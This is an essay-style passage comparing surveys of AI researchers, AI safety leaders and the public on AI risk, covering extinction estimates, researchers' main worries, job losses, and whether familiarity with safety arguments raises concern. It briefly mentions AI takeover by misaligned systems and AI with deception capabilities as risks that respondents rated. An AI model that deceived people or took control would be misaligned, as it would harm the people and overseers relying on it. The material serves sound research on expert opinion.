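Coxon and Hubinger reported what people at Anthropic believe, but two posts on X can't show how many AI researchers agree with them. Surveys give a better idea. The results of three surveys differ widely, but they can all be right because the surveys asked different people different questions. In one, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. In another, 3.4 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the third, the median leader in AI safety gave a 25 per cent chance.

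### A 5 per cent chance

The 5 per cent figure comes from a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey team offered payment, and 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part.

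They asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and ...". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), was 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 per cent, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.2.

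Some other participants were asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. It should have been lower than the 5 per cent median for the broad question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The reason may be that people like round numbers. On the broad question 47 per cent of researchers said 10 per cent or more, and on the narrow one 51 per cent did, which was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

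When Grace and colleagues asked these researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68 per cent thought good results for humanity were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" results, such as extinction. In answer to another question, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, so some researchers evidently find popular fears confused but do not rule out extinction.

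Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat, and criticises effective altruists for being preoccupied with the subject. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, helped pay for the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey answered two of four questions about extinction or something like it, and that the median answer to each of the four was 5 or 10 per cent. Small changes of wording therefore made little difference, but all four questions mentioned extinction, so they can't show what people would have said without that prompt.

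Larger changes to how the question is asked might affect the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw the odds of some other rare events. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be harder to sway, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

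The low response rate seems a smaller problem. It would make the estimates too high if people who fear AI were more likely to respond, but the invitation revealed little about the subject. Only 10 per cent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, a much lower share than in a group made up largely of campaigners.

The same group gave inconsistent answers about jobs, which is a better reason to treat the 5 per cent as rough. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of doing so for every *occupation* until 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a gap of 69 years makes little sense. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet OpenAI's models solved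 the Navier–Stokes problem only three years after the survey.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts who took part gave 3 per cent. Both figures exclude disempowerment, so they should be somewhat lower than the answers to Grace's question, but this does not explain the large gap between the two groups.

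The 2023 answers are dated, because researchers gave them less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, before AI agents could do much on their own. Other researchers still use them as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers that 241 language models gave to the same question. Those models learned from human writing, so their 10 per cent estimate isn't independent evidence about the danger.

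### One greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) thought it was a mistake to treat researchers as forecasters. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other concerns. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

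The paper came out in March 2026, but the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large public archive since 2020. The response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who began the survey, but the analysis covers only 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. The team offered no payment and wrote only in English. They acknowledge that people who find such questions interesting were probably more likely to reply.

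The 3,718 written answers were sorted by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9 per cent, misinformation at 8.8 and lost jobs at 7.1. Existential risk was lower, at 3.4 per cent. One researcher wrote that the danger was not a rogue machine like HAL or Skynet but people who deploy much stupider AI for their own benefit.

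The result depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, since one answer could count in more than one category. Some of those people were probably thinking of ordinary failures, so the true share with this kind of worry is between 3.4 and 12 per cent. But combining categories also raises the share for other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one sorts the answers, a takeover was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024.

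O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers' worries varied with what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1 per cent named existential risk or alignment and 10 per cent named hype. The survey did not define AGI, so the two groups may have had different things in mind.

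Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the survey, concludes "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because a question that lets each person name one worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else. The survey does show that people who hear only from worried researchers get a poor idea of what most of the field thinks about from day to day.

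### What safety leaders say

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

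The 25 per cent is not an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone. The question did not mention AI. One respondent thought outright extinction would be hard to bring about and mostly had indirect causes in mind, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment significantly more likely.

The organisers also asked where people working on existential risk should put more of their resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. They most favoured new investment in advocacy and policy. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14 fields, with 15 per cent choosing it among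 their top three. These answers are about changes to present spending, so a leader may think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want additional resources to go elsewhere.

A critic complained online that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, pointed them to memos promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers accepted the point about who was invited, but replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before and had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Even so, the attendees can't be assumed to represent everyone who works on AI safety.

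### Why the figures do not contradict one another

Researchers, like voters, can think a danger is possible without worrying about it most. Every AI researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something else, such as misinformation, which was already happening in 2024 and which they could do something about immediately.

The difference between 5 and 25 per cent has more to do with who answered. People who think the chance of extinction is close to zero rarely spend a career trying to reduce it, so a meeting of safety leaders will include few of them. Kestin and Soares point out that selection can also work the other way, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to build it, and so never publish at an AI conference.

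Academics and AI safety researchers also differ in how willing they are to speculate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) is an academic's account of an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. One concern there was how to stop an AI system from sending out space probes to take over most of the universe. The academics disliked such speculation. Their field had earned a bad name for overpromising, which led to the slumps called "AI winters", and they had learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. But the author found that AI researchers could hardly name a task that AI would surely be unable to do soon. Some expected AI to surpass people at every mental task before long and yet, the author writes, "seem to live their lives as before".

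### Whether knowledge brings concern

Safety researchers sometimes suspect that their colleagues are calm because they have never studied the arguments. Severin Field (2025) tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. He asked how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

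Many of the researchers surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Fifteen per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

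The link was weak in places. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

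Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the arguments. He may be right, but worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about it. A person's job could also explain both the worry and the familiarity. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many took the job because they were worried. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his study from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety.

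His survey included a small related experiment. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news story did. Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than the correlations are, but it is still not strong, since only 87 people reached that part of the survey and a few minutes of reading does not amount to knowing a subject.

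Kestin and Soares found a larger effect at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies would go largely unimpeded. The median rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

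The arguments can persuade newcomers, at least briefly. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, nobody heard a different talk for comparison, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Before the talk, the people who knew the most about the arguments were no more worried than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge brings concern. The two studies suggest that hearing the arguments raises concern in some people, but that much of the pattern Field found comes from worried people seeking the arguments out.

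### Newer evidence

Most of these surveys cover one fear in detail or let people name only one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. This removes disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be within five years.

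If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts expected the most severe harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. They gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave reckless competition between developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance, and 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance. With practical safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance. "Inequality and unemployment" was one of them, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

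These percentages are not comparable with Grace's 5 per cent, because "catastrophe" included much smaller harms. It covered more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Two million people who each lost $50,000 in pay would reach that amount. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the numbers summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The study is more useful for ranking the risks, and it suggests that experts who consider a long list of them take lost work seriously, along with weapons and AI takeover.

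Opinions about the speed of AI development may have changed the most. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

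That would put researchers close to the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The change among researchers is probably real, given what happened between 2023 and 2026, but its size is uncertain because the 2023 proposal was "slower" over five years and the 2026 proposal was "slow or stop" at the frontier.

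*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July by AI company employees, warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signers include John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and OpenAI's Pachocki. Because only people who agree with the letter sign it, it can't show what share of their colleagues agree.

### Researchers and the public compared

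The public has been more pessimistic about jobs than the experts. In a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared American adults with 1,013 people it described as AI experts. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. The experts may know more about what AI can't do, but that doesn't mean they know how employers will behave. Their own jobs were also among the safest at the time, which may have made them more optimistic.

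The gap between researchers and the public depends on the question. Grace and colleagues found that 47 per cent of AI researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in a future where near-full automation left most people economically powerless. In two American polls from 2023, 50 and 68 per cent of the public considered AI's effect on employment an important concern. The researchers were asked about a much more extreme scenario than job losses, so their lower figure doesn't show that they cared less about unemployment.

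Researchers and the public agree more closely about harms than about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers a list of possible harms that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey of the public. The top three for both groups were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with one another.

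Researchers were much more positive than the British public about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers and 57 per cent of the public thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9 per cent of researchers and 28 per cent of the public thought the risks were greater. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, but those who worked in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

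Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. They grouped 2,352 AI scientists (about 8 per cent of those they had contacted) and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 per cent of the public were ambivalent. Another 21 per cent of scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Many researchers who sound positive about AI may therefore see as much danger in it as the public does, but much more benefit.

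No single survey has put all four main fears to the public, AI researchers and AI safety researchers in the same words. The table gives the closest matches, and leaves a cell without a figure where the available question was too different:

| Fear | Public | AI researchers | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 64% expected fewer jobs (Pew, 2025) | 39% of AI experts expected fewer jobs (Pew, 2025) | No comparable figure |
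| Misuse | 85% were concerned about deepfake video and audio (YouGov, 2023) | 86% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-made false information (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | No comparable figure |
| Accidents | No comparable figure | Academics' average agreement that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly: 2.9 out of 5 (Field) | Average agreement with the same statement: 1.3 out of 5 (Field) |
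| Extinction | No comparable figure | Median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with no time limit (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 (Summit on Existential Security, 2026) |

Scores in the row on accidents run from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and the safety researchers' score comes from about ten people at most. The gap is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, though a larger sample could change its size. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about extinction, but mostly about how worried they were or whether they thought it likely, and neither answer can be converted into a percentage chance.

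The safety leaders' 43 votes for more work on takeover by people concern a form of misuse, but they measure spending priorities, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for deepfakes. None of these surveys reports safety researchers' answers about jobs separately, so they don't show whether these researchers care more or less than the public about job losses.
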